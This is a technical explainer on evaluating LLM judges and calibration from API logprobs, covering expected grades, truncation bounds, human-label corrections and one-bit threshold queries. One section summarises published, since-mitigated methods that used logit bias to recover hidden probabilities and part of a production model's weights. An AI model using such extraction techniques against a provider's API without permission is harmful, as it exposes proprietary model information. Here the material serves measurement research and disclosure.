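G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early method for using a judge's probabilities. It had GPT-4 reason about a text and grade it, then multiplied each possible grade by its probability and added the results. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues note in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) that G-Eval's scores agreed better with human ratings than those of older measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared words.

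*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the grade probabilities in G-Eval need not add up to one, because the judge also gives some probability to tokens that are not grades. Suppose a judge on a scale from 1 to 5 gives the grade 5 a probability of 0.70 and the grade 4 a probability of 0.28. Multiplying each grade by its probability and adding the results gives 4.62. Dividing that by 0.98, the total probability of the two grades, gives 4.714. Without this step, a text loses points whenever the judge might have written something other than a grade.

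*TrustJudge* describes its normalization as a softmax over logits, but its printed equation applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves. In the example, with probabilities of zero for the other three grades, that equation would give a score of 3.37. Applying the softmax to the logprobs of the returned grades gives the correct score of 4.714.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the average grade is better than the most likely one. Four judges graded pairs of responses for which the human preference was known, and a judge was right if the preferred response got the higher score. A tie counted as half. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for two of the judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when they graded each response separately from 1 to 9:

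| Judge | Reasons first | Accuracy, most likely grade | Accuracy, average grade | Spread of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.101 |

The last column is the average standard deviation of the grade distribution, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, it puts nearly all the probability on one grade, so averaging over the grades helps less. For Llama, the advantage of averaging fell from 7.1 points to 3.1.

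Much of that advantage comes from ties. Llama's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 35 percent of pairs, and on those pairs the average still picked the right response 69 percent of the time.

*TrustJudge* compares a judge's scores with its own direct comparisons of the same responses. When Llama-3.1-70B gave whole-number grades, they conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23.3 percent of pairs. A G-Eval-style sum reduced this to 15.8 percent, and the full *TrustJudge* method, which also uses a 100-point scale, reduced it to 14.9 percent. Fewer ties also explain part of this drop, because two equal grades count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

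Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that average grades usually agreed better with human ratings than most likely grades did. When they combined the outputs of several small judges, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 using only the most likely grades, 0.310 using only the averages and 0.367 using both.

### Grades the API does not return

Truncation affects an expected score when some grades are not on the list. Let $a$ be the total probability of the returned grades and $m$ that of the missing ones, as in the multiple-choice case. Let $R$ be the average of the returned grades and $\bar s_m$ the average of the missing ones, both weighted by probability. The true expected score is

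$$S=\frac{aR+m\,\bar s_m}{a+m}$$

and the error is therefore

$$R-S=\frac{m}{a+m}\,(R-\bar s_m)$$

The first factor is the share of the total grade probability that belongs to the missing grades. This share is also the relative error in multiple-choice confidence. The second factor is the distance between the returned and missing grades, which cannot exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The evaluator knows neither $m$ nor $\bar s_m$, but the last returned probability and the missing mass limit the probabilities of missing grades just as they do for missing answer letters. To find the lowest possible score, the evaluator gives the lowest missing grade the most probability these limits allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and stops when the missing mass runs out or the next grade would no longer lower the average. To find the highest possible score, the evaluator starts from the highest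 missing grade and works down, stopping when the missing mass runs out or the next grade would no longer raise the average.

In the example, the API returns the grades 5 and 4 but not 3, 2 or 1. With $k=20$ and a 20th probability of 0.0002, each of the three can have at most 0.0002:

$$S\ge\frac{4.62+0.0002\,(3+2+1)}{0.98+0.0006}=4.713$$

All the missing grades are below the reported 4.714, so they can only lower the score. The true value is between 4.713 and 4.714.

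With $k=5$, suppose the other three returned tokens have probabilities of 0.004 each, which leaves a missing mass of 0.008. In the worst case, the grades 1 and 2 have 0.004 each:

$$S\ge\frac{4.62+0.004\,(2+1)}{0.98+0.008}=4.688$$

The possible error is now 0.026, about 16 times as large as with 20 tokens, but still less than 1 percent of the scale.

### Long scales and grades of several tokens

On a scale from 1 to 100, a list of 20 tokens can contain at most a fifth of the grades. Suppose all 20 returned tokens are grades, with a total probability of 0.95 and an average of 80, and the last has a probability of 0.01. No missing grade can have a higher probability than that, so the missing 0.05 must be spread over at least five grades. If the list omits both the lowest five grades and the highest five, the true score could be anywhere from 76.2 to 80.9. As a share of the scale, this interval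 is more than 100 times as wide as the one for five grades and 20 tokens. The missing grades are probably close to the returned ones, which would make the real error much smaller, but an evaluator can't confirm this from the list.

Some tokenizers also split numbers into digits. A judge might give the first digit "8" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, and then write "8". The API then returns probabilities for the second digit only after "8". If the average grade starting with "8" is 83, the expected score could be anywhere from 77.8 to 81.4, because the second digit after "7" is unknown. This is true even if every list of probabilities covers the whole vocabulary. If the judge might have stopped after "7" and given a grade of 7, the lower limit falls to 52.6.

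The same problem arises when a judge grades two responses in one output, because the second grade depends on the first. To get the full distribution, Wang and colleagues would have needed a continuation for each possible first grade, but they used only the one that followed the judge's most likely first grade.

The evidence that long scales improve judging is mixed. When Wang and colleagues switched from 9 grades to 99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's average grade on RewardBench fell from 88.0 to 86.7 percent, while Llama's stayed at 79.3 percent. *TrustJudge* reports fewer conflicts with finer scales. In *JudgeMoE*, each of five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. Averaging over token probabilities already gives scores between the whole numbers, so a short scale is safer when the list of probabilities is truncated.

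### Floor values for missing grades

Some evaluators give missing grades a small fixed probability instead of leaving them out. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 5. The API returned 20 logprobs, and the researchers gave any grade not among them a probability of 0.00001 (a logprob of about −11.5).

They used the five logprobs for conformal prediction, a method that learns from human-rated examples to predict a range of scores that should contain the human rating 90 percent of the time. Changing the floor to −9 or −15 did not measurably change the width of the ranges or how often they contained the rating. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the samples had a missing grade, so even a bad floor could hardly have changed the overall results.

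Few grades were missing, even though Gemini's top grade had a probability above 0.99 in 83 percent of cases. This can happen because APIs return the highest-ranked tokens, however small their probabilities, and the other digits can rank just behind the chosen one at the position of a score. If the list held only five tokens, a single variant such as "five" would push out one of the five grades.

A floor of 0.00001 gives almost the same expected score as renormalizing. In the example, the score is 4.7142 with the floor and 4.7143 with renormalizing, although with $k=5$ the true value could be as low as 4.688. Renormalizing is simpler, and evaluators can report the bound alongside the score.

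The floor matters more when a later step uses logarithms. *JudgeMoE* combines judges with a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities for each grade, and Liu and colleagues warn that one near-zero value can sharply lower a grade's combined weight. In a plain geometric mean of two judges, replacing one judge's true probability of 0.0002 with 0.00001 divides that weight by about 4.5. A fixed floor can also be higher than a missing grade's probability could be. If the 20th and last returned token has a probability of 0.0000001, a missing grade cannot have a probability of 0.00001, so evaluators who need a value should never use one above the last returned probability.

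If the list contains no grades, the evaluator needs a default score. Wang and colleagues gave a response the lowest grade, 1, when they found no valid grade token. If this happens to one in 100 of a system's responses and the others average 7 on the nine-point scale, the system's average falls by 0.06, a larger change than truncation is likely to cause. This penalty falls mainly on systems whose responses lead the judge to answer in an unexpected form.

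### Reading the wrong position

An evaluator can also read probabilities from the wrong place in the output. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user asked GPT-4.1 to grade a text from 1 to 10 and got an 8. But in the logprobs the user looked up, 7 had a probability of 0.000000015, and 8 was about 1,600 times less likely.

Someone who replied suggested that the user had read the wrong token. In the structured format the user had requested, a space can come before the number as a separate token, and that space would have had nearly all the probability at its position. The same person asked GPT-4.1 a yes-or-no question, read the correct position, and found ordinary probabilities of 90.5 percent for "no" and 9.5 percent for "yes".

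Renormalizing would have hidden the mistake, because dividing the two tiny probabilities by their sum gives an expected score of 7.0006, which makes the judge seem almost certain of a grade it did not give. Evaluators can catch this mistake by checking that the token generated at the chosen position matches the grade in the text, and by adding up the grade probabilities before dividing. When the output format did not fix the position, Wang and colleagues used the last position where the grades together had more than half of the probability.

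Finding the position of the score is harder when a judge reasons first, because its reasoning may contain other numbers, such as "Step 2". Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues looked for the first grade after "Score:". If that failed, they looked for one soon after the word "score" or "rating". If that also failed, they took the last digit from 1 to 5 in the output. They checked 100 outputs from each of three judges by hand and found no errors, but the error rate for any one judge could still be as high as about 3 percent.

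### From single scores to a system's average

If the judge's logits lie on a BF16 grid with steps of 0.125, rounding can move the score of 4.714 by up to 0.026 from its value in exact arithmetic, as much as truncation with five tokens can. But evaluators usually report a system's average score over many responses, and rounding errors largely cancel in an average, as they do in perplexity. Over 1,000 responses, the average would typically be off by only about 0.0003.

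Truncation errors do not shrink in this way, because they tend to go in the same direction for similar responses. When a response gets high grades, the missing grades are mostly low, so the reported score is too high. When it gets low grades, the missing grades are mostly high, so the reported score is too low. If a judge gives 1 a probability of 0.70 and 2 a probability of 0.28, the reported score is 1.286, but with $k=5$ the true score could be as high as 1.312. Truncation therefore tends to exaggerate the gap between a strong system and a weak one, by up to 0.052 in these examples.

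When two systems are compared, the error cancels if the judge's grade distributions for them are similar. It favors one system if the judge puts more probability on unlisted low grades for that system's responses. Suppose systems A and B both have a reported average of 4.714 with $k=5$. The judge gives grades 1 to 3 no probability for A's responses, but for B's it gives them as much as they can have without appearing in the list. B's true average is then 4.688, which is 0.026 below A's.

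Such differences are small compared with a judge's disagreements with people. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's marks made it look 12.7 points less accurate, an error too large for any treatment of missing tokens to correct.

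### Correcting the average with human labels

An evaluator can estimate a judge's bias by having people rate some of the same responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, the oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct responses it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of incorrect responses it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the responses is correct, the judge accepts a share

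$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60 percent of responses when half are correct, and the formula corrects this to 50 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that such a judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the figure is above that. They simulated the correction with 1,000 responses to evaluate and 200 human labels, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time.

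The correction can fail when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. For one dataset, the paper estimates specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates are negative. The corrected estimate may also be less precise than one from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than an average of the same number of human labels.

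Prediction-powered inference also works for scores on a scale. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over all $N$ responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample of $n$:

$$\hat H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-R_j)$$

Here $H_j$ is the human rating. Suppose a judge's scores average 4.30 over 5,000 responses. On a random 200 of them, the judge averages 4.28 and people average 4.05, a difference of 0.23. The corrected average is $4.30-0.23$, or 4.07. If the differences between human and judge ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction has a standard error of about 0.06. That is much larger than most truncation errors, so truncation alone is a poor reason to collect human ratings.

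PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that PPI++ is more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for yes-or-no verdicts.

Comparing two systems is harder, because a judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler applied several corrections to Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma and Qwen in biology and mathematics. The figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses:

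| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |

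Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models made the error worse in both subjects. The formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, so a weak judge magnifies any mistake in the assumed rates. In biology, $q_0+q_1-1$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ gave the correct direction of the difference in biology, but its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating $q_0+q_1-1$ for each model first, and weakening the conclusion if the values are low or far apart.

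### When human labels also absorb API distortion

There appears to be no published test of these corrections on truncated or rounded judge scores, but prediction-powered inference should remain unbiased. Its expected value is $\mathbb E[R]+\mathbb E[H]-\mathbb E[R]$, which equals $\mathbb E[H]$ whatever the errors in $R$. If truncation had raised every judge score in the example by 0.02, the judge's two averages would be 4.32 and 4.30, and the corrected result would still be 4.07. Errors from rounding, a floor value or even the wrong token position would cancel in the same way, though a badly distorted score makes the result less precise. Rogan–Gladen also accounts for these errors, because they already affect the sensitivity and specificity that the evaluator measures.

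This works only if the distortion is the same for the labeled responses as for the rest. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's specificity as 0.70, and a change to the API then lowers it to 0.68. If half of the responses are correct, the judge accepts 61 percent of them all instead of 60, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 51.7 percent instead of 50. The correction increases the error from 1 point to 1.7, whereas prediction-powered inference as written above would have left it at 1 point.

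The mix of good and poor responses also matters, because truncation raises high scores and lowers low ones. If the labeled responses are mostly good and the others mostly poor, prediction-powered inference subtracts an error of the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased whenever the average gap between human and judge scores differs between the two sets. Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this by comparing Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which learns to convert continuous judge scores into human ones. That method needed fewer samples, but its estimate was off by 0.14 when 30 or 70 percent of the labeled responses were correct, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007.

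Drawing the human-labeled responses at random from those under evaluation avoids a systematic difference in mix between the two sets. Evaluators should not replace items that have missing grades or label only the responses the judge was unsure about. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these corrections assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label, although newer methods relax this assumption.

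Both corrections estimate what people would say on average. They do not recover the judge's exact score, so anyone studying the judge itself still has to rely on the truncation bounds.

If the API shortens its list or the provider changes the judge during an evaluation, the evaluator can rerun the judge on all the responses, including the labeled ones. Fiedler points out that even replacing the judge requires no new human labels, because people rated the responses rather than the judge's output.

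## What can be bounded, and what extra queries can recover

An evaluator can model the probabilities that an API leaves out, bound them by working out every value they could have, or send the API a different kind of request. Modeling gives a single estimate, but it depends on assumptions about tokens that the evaluator never saw. Bounds require no such assumptions and are often narrow enough to be useful. Some APIs let users shift a model's logits, and one shifted request per question is enough to estimate a Brier score without bias, even if the API returns no probabilities.

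### When the reason for the gap can be ignored

A truncated list is coarsened data, meaning that we learn only that a value lies in some set. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) gives a general theory of such data, which covers rounded, censored and missing values. For an API response, the value is the full probability vector $p$, and the set $U$ contains every vector that fits the response. If the API returns 20 tokens and the last has probability 0.0005, $U$ contains all probability vectors with those 20 values and no other entry above 0.0005.

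*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) distinguishes the event that the true value lies in a set $U$ from the event that someone reports $U$. The Monty Hall problem shows why this matters. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3, which is empty. The prize must be behind door 1 or door 2, but door 2 is twice as likely, because the host always opens door 3 if the prize is behind door 2 and only half the time if it is behind door 1.

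Data are coarsened at random if this cannot happen, that is, if the chance of reporting $U$ is the same for every value in $U$. Writing $\lambda_U$ for that chance and $\theta$ for the parameters of the evaluator's model of $p$, Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, shows that

$$P_\theta(U\text{ reported})=\lambda_U\,P_\theta(p\in U)$$

When the evaluator compares the likelihoods of two values of $\theta$, the factor $\lambda_U$ cancels, so the evaluator can ignore how the data became incomplete. Heitjan and Rubin also require the parameters of the coarsening process to be distinct from $\theta$, since otherwise $\lambda_U$ would be evidence about $\theta$.

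A fixed top-$k$ rule meets the condition. Apart from exact ties, the full vector determines the list, so every vector in $U$ produces that list with probability 1. The same is true of rounding to a fixed grid. The rule can also vary at random. If a gateway sends some requests to a host that returns 5 tokens and others to a host that returns 20, the data are still coarsened at random as long as the choice of host is independent of the probabilities.

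But calculating the $P_\theta(p\in U)$ term in the likelihood still requires a model of the tail. Suppose the letter C is missing from a list whose last probability is 0.0005. If C's probability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.0005, its average is 0.00025. If the logarithm of C's probability is instead uniformly distributed between $\log(10^{-9})$ and $\log(0.0005)$, the average probability is about 0.00004. An evaluator can use questions on which C did make the list to see how often its probability exceeds the cutoff, but not how it is distributed below the cutoff. The evaluator could estimate the shape of the tail from an open-weight model, but would then have to assume that the commercial model's tail is similar.

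### Gaps that depend on the hidden values

OpenAI's API also returns no logprobs when the model calls a function, such as a search tool supplied by the developer, according to users in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* and *Logit_bias not working as expected*. A model may be more likely to search when it is unsure. Suppose its confidence averages 0.55 on half the questions and 0.90 on the other half, and it searches on 40 percent of the first half and 5 percent of the second. Its true average confidence is 0.725, but the average over the questions with logprobs is 0.765, so ignoring the missing questions makes the model look more confident than it is.

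Masked tokens cause a subtler problem, because the model's choice of a token is evidence about its hidden probability. In the poem from *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, the API returned −9999 instead of the logprob of "are", which had a probability of at most 0.0031. The chance that the model would write "are" is that hidden probability, which differs between the vectors in $U$. If every value up to 0.0031 was equally likely beforehand, the average was 0.0016. Given that the model drew this token, larger values become more likely and the average rises to 0.0021. The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the likelihood by the token's unknown probability, provided the server samples at temperature 1 without a cutoff. Evaluators cannot make this correction for function calls, because outsiders do not know how the decision to search depends on the model's confidence.

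### Bounds on the Brier score

Without a model of the tail, the evaluator can report every result consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification, for surveys with missing answers and similar problems. It requires only that the true vector lies in $U$, so it remains valid even when the data are not coarsened at random.

Each item first gets an interval for its true score. For a multiple-choice answer, if every missing answer token belongs to a competing answer, the reported confidence is the upper end, and the earlier limit on the missing tokens' probability gives the lower end. The following ten intervals are wider than usual, as they might be if an API returned five tokens and the model often opened with words other than its answer:

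| Item | Lowest score | Highest score (as reported) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | No |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.66 | No |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.64 | Yes |

The Brier score averages one term per item, so the evaluator can bound each item separately. A correct answer contributes least at its highest score and most at its lowest, and an incorrect answer does the reverse. Item 5 contributes between $0.16^2$ and $0.24^2$, or 0.026 to 0.058, and item 3 between $0.92^2$ and $0.95^2$, or 0.846 to 0.903. Averaging the ten lower limits and the ten upper limits separately puts the Brier score between 0.162 and 0.183, compared with 0.170 from the reported scores.

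An item with no usable probabilities has a much wider interval. If nothing is known about its score, it can contribute anything from 0 to 1, so every 1% of items like this widens the bounds on the Brier score by 0.01. If 2% of items were like this, the bounds would widen by about as much as they do from truncation in the whole example. The evaluator can narrow the interval slightly if the model always gives its most likely answer. With four options, that answer must have a score of at least 0.25, so a correct item contributes at most 0.5625.

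### Bounds on calibration error

Calibration error is harder to bound, because ECE first adds up the errors in each bin and then takes absolute values. With $Y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the evaluator has to find the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac1N\sum_{b}\Big|\sum_{i\in b}(Y_i-S_i)\Big|$$

over all scores within the intervals. Moving a score can change both the size of a bin's error and the bin to which an item belongs.

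Suppose the bins run from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, and a score of exactly 0.8 goes into the upper one. Only item 5 can be in either bin. If it is in the upper bin, that bin's scores exceed its correct answers by a total of 0.53 to 0.67, and the lower bin's correct answers exceed its scores by 0.47 to 0.64. Adding the two ranges and dividing by ten gives an ECE between 0.100 and 0.131. If item 5 is in the lower bin, these differences are 0.73 to 0.83 and 0.67 to 0.88 respectively, and the ECE is between 0.140 and 0.171.

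The bounds on ECE are therefore 0.100 and 0.171, although no allowed set of scores gives a value between 0.131 and 0.140. Both bounds come from a mixture of low and high scores. ECE is largest when the overconfident upper bin has its highest scores and the underconfident lower bin has its lowest. An evaluator who calculates ECE from all the lowest scores and then from all the highest will miss both bounds, getting 0.161 and 0.114.

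On a larger test, only items whose intervals contain a bin edge make the search difficult. Once each of these items is assigned to a bin, a bin's largest absolute error occurs when its scores are all at their highest or all at their lowest, and its smallest is zero if the error can change sign between these extremes. Ten items that could each fall in either of two bins give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Hundreds of such items require an integer-programming solver, which can rule out most combinations without trying them.

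### Two kinds of uncertainty

The bounds cover only the scores the model could have received on these ten questions, not how it would do on other questions. At the reported scores, the ten contributions to the Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.288, so their average has a standard error of 0.091. That is more than four times the full width of the bounds (0.021), so with ten questions sampling error matters much more than truncation.

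Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the bounds. On 1,000 questions with the same mix of scores and outcomes, the standard error falls to 0.009, while the bounds stay at 0.162 and 0.183. At about 2,900 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around the reported score is as narrow as the gap between the bounds. Beyond that, a longer token list would help more than additional questions.

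An evaluator can report both kinds of uncertainty in a single range that runs from the lower end of the lower bound's confidence interval to the upper end of the upper bound's. With 1,000 questions, this range is 0.145 to 0.201. Publishing the bounds separately as well lets readers see which part of the range would shrink with more data. The bounds don't show which values between them are more likely, so there is no reason to prefer their midpoint as an estimate.

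### Using a logit bias to reveal missing tokens

Some APIs let users set a logit bias, a number that the server adds to a chosen token's logit before picking the next token. OpenAI's help page gives a range of −100 to 100. Its API used to calculate the reported logprobs after adding the bias, so outsiders could push an omitted token onto the list of reported tokens and then calculate its original probability.

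Adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^b$. If $p'$ is the token's probability after the shift, then, as Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{-b}\,\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

For example, if C had a probability of 0.248 with a bias of 7, its odds were 0.330. Dividing the odds by $e^7$, or 1,097, gives an original probability of 0.0003.

This formula fails if the bias is so large that the server rounds $p'$ to 1. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoid the problem by comparing the shifted token with one that the user left alone. The bias does not affect the ratio between the two tokens except by the known factor $e^b$, so

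$$p_C=p_A\,\frac{p'_C}{p'_A}\,e^{-b}$$

In the earlier example with $k=20$, the API returned 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B but omitted C and D, so the true confidence in A could only be bounded between 0.6659 and 0.6667. Suppose a second request with a bias of 7 on both C and D returned 0.417 for A, 0.229 for C and 0.076 for D. The original probabilities of C and D would then be 0.0003 and 0.0001, and this one extra request would narrow the interval to a single value, 0.6/0.9004, or 0.6664.

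Random variation complicates the calculation because the two responses may come from slightly different versions of the distribution. Finlayson and colleagues treated OpenAI's API as choosing at random among a few such versions. They applied no bias to the two most likely tokens and used the difference between those tokens' logprobs to identify which version had produced each response. Biasing other tokens doesn't change that difference, so an evaluator could use it to match responses from the same version.

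Recovering the probabilities of a few answer letters took few extra requests, but a measure such as entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes 25,000 requests for a single position when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each request returns five.

Morris and colleagues published a method in 2023 that measures the gap between two logits without using logprobs. The user raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token instead of its usual first choice. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits, and the user can find it by binary search. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, this kind of search took about ten requests per logit, and their best version took 3.7.

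### The change of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their method before publishing it because it could also reveal part of a model's weights. They report that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user of OpenAI's API reports that from March 3 the bias still influenced which token the model wrote but no longer affected the reported logprobs. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed the same change on March 4, 2024, and also noticed that the maximum list length had increased from 5 tokens to 20. Evaluators could no longer use the bias to calculate missing probabilities exactly, but the longer list gave them much tighter bounds.

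Old evaluation code can now give badly wrong answers without an error message. If an evaluator adds a bias of 7 to B, the API still reports B's original probability of 0.3. Code that tries to undo the bias would then divide B's share relative to A by 1,097 and get about 0.0003. An evaluator can check an API by adding a bias to a token already on the list and seeing whether its reported logprob changes.

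Evaluators also can't get around the change by forcing the model to write C, because the API masks the logprob of any generated token outside the top 20. But they can still see which token the model writes, which lets them test whether a hidden probability is above or below a chosen value.

### Turning one answer into a threshold test

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this remaining effect to measure calibration without any logprobs. Their method applies to questions with two possible answers, each a single token. Let $z_+$ be the logit of the positive answer and $z_-$ that of the negative one, and let $S$ be the positive answer's share of their combined probability. For any threshold $t$,

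$$S\ge t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_+-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\;\ge\;z_-$$

The evaluator adds a bias of $-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ to the positive answer and asks for the most likely token. If the model still gives the positive answer, $S$ is at least $t$.

In the Danube example, "Yes" had a logit of 4 and "No" had 1, so $S$ was 0.953. To test a threshold of 0.8, the evaluator lowers the logit of "Yes" by 1.39, to 2.61. This is still higher than the logit of "No", so $S$ is at least 0.8. For a threshold of 0.96, the evaluator lowers "Yes" by 3.18, to 0.82, which is below "No", so $S$ is less than 0.96. With only these changes, however, the model would write "It" both times, because that token had a logit of 3. Plaud and colleagues therefore also add 50 to the logits of both answers, which puts them far above every other token without changing the gap between them.

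They checked the method with 4,000 requests to four open-weight models, using thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Every time, the model wrote one of the two permitted answers, and that answer agreed with the exact score.

Repeating the test with different thresholds would determine each question's score but multiply the number of requests. Plaud and colleagues instead allow one test per question, which takes as many requests as an ordinary evaluation, and estimate the Brier score and calibration error without learning any individual score.

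### An unbiased Brier score

For each question, the evaluator draws a threshold $T$ at random between 0 and 1 and runs the test. Let $Q$ be 1 if $S\ge T$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the positive answer is correct. The question's estimated contribution to the Brier score is

$$\hat\phi=2\big[\,Y(1-T)(1-Q)+(1-Y)\,T\,Q\,\big]$$

Suppose the positive answer is correct and its hidden score is 0.8. If the threshold is below 0.8, the model passes the test and the contribution is 0. If the threshold is 0.9, the model fails and the contribution is $2\times0.1$, or 0.2. Averaged over all thresholds, the contribution is

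$$\int_{0.8}^{1}2(1-t)\,dt=0.2^2=0.04$$

which is the exact squared error. The same calculation works for any score and outcome, so the average over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score.

The evaluator must know the threshold. Sampling one answer at temperature 1 also amounts to comparing $S$ with a random number between 0 and 1, but the server draws that number and does not reveal it, so a single sample cannot give an unbiased Brier score. Correcting for sampling noise requires at least two samples per question.

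Plaud and colleagues prove that the random thresholds raise the variance of the estimate above that of the ordinary Brier score, computed from exact scores, by $J/N$, where $J$ is at most 1/3. With 1,000 questions, the added noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.018, and usually less. For a calibrated model whose scores follow the Beta(2,2) distribution used earlier, $J$ is 0.081, and the standard error with 1,000 questions rises from 0.0056 to 0.0106. An evaluator would need about 3,600 questions to match the precision that exact scores give with 1,000.

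The method can also fill gaps in ordinary data. If neither answer is on the list for 2 percent of the items in a yes-or-no test, the evaluator can use one threshold test for each of those items and exact scores for the rest. On a test of 1,000 questions, this removes the 0.02 that the missing items would add to the width of the bounds, and adds random noise of at most 0.0026.

Log loss also has an unbiased one-bit estimate, but its added variance has no upper limit. If the positive answer is correct and the model gives it a score of 0.01, the added variance for that question alone is 78. The variance is this large because the model passes only if the threshold is very low, and the rare thresholds close to the hidden score add very large values to the estimate. Plaud and colleagues reduce the variance by drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions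 about short texts, this lowered the typical error in the log loss from about 1.15 to 0.26.

### A slower estimate of calibration error

For calibration error, the evaluator uses the boundaries between $M$ bins as thresholds. The evaluator randomly splits the questions into $M$ equal groups and uses the same threshold for every question in a group. The difference between two groups can show how the model does on questions with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, even though no single test can show that a score lies in that range.

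Suppose 60 percent of the group tested at 0.6 pass, and the positive answer is correct for 80 percent of those. In the group tested at 0.8, 40 percent pass and the figure is 90 percent. Plaud and colleagues use the midpoint of the bin, 0.7, in place of the hidden scores. The bin's contribution is

$$0.6\,(0.8-0.7)-0.4\,(0.9-0.7)=-0.02$$

The negative sign means the model is overconfident in this range. The calculation implies that 20 percent of all questions have scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and that the positive answer is correct for 60 percent of them. Adding the absolute values over all bins gives the estimated calibration error.

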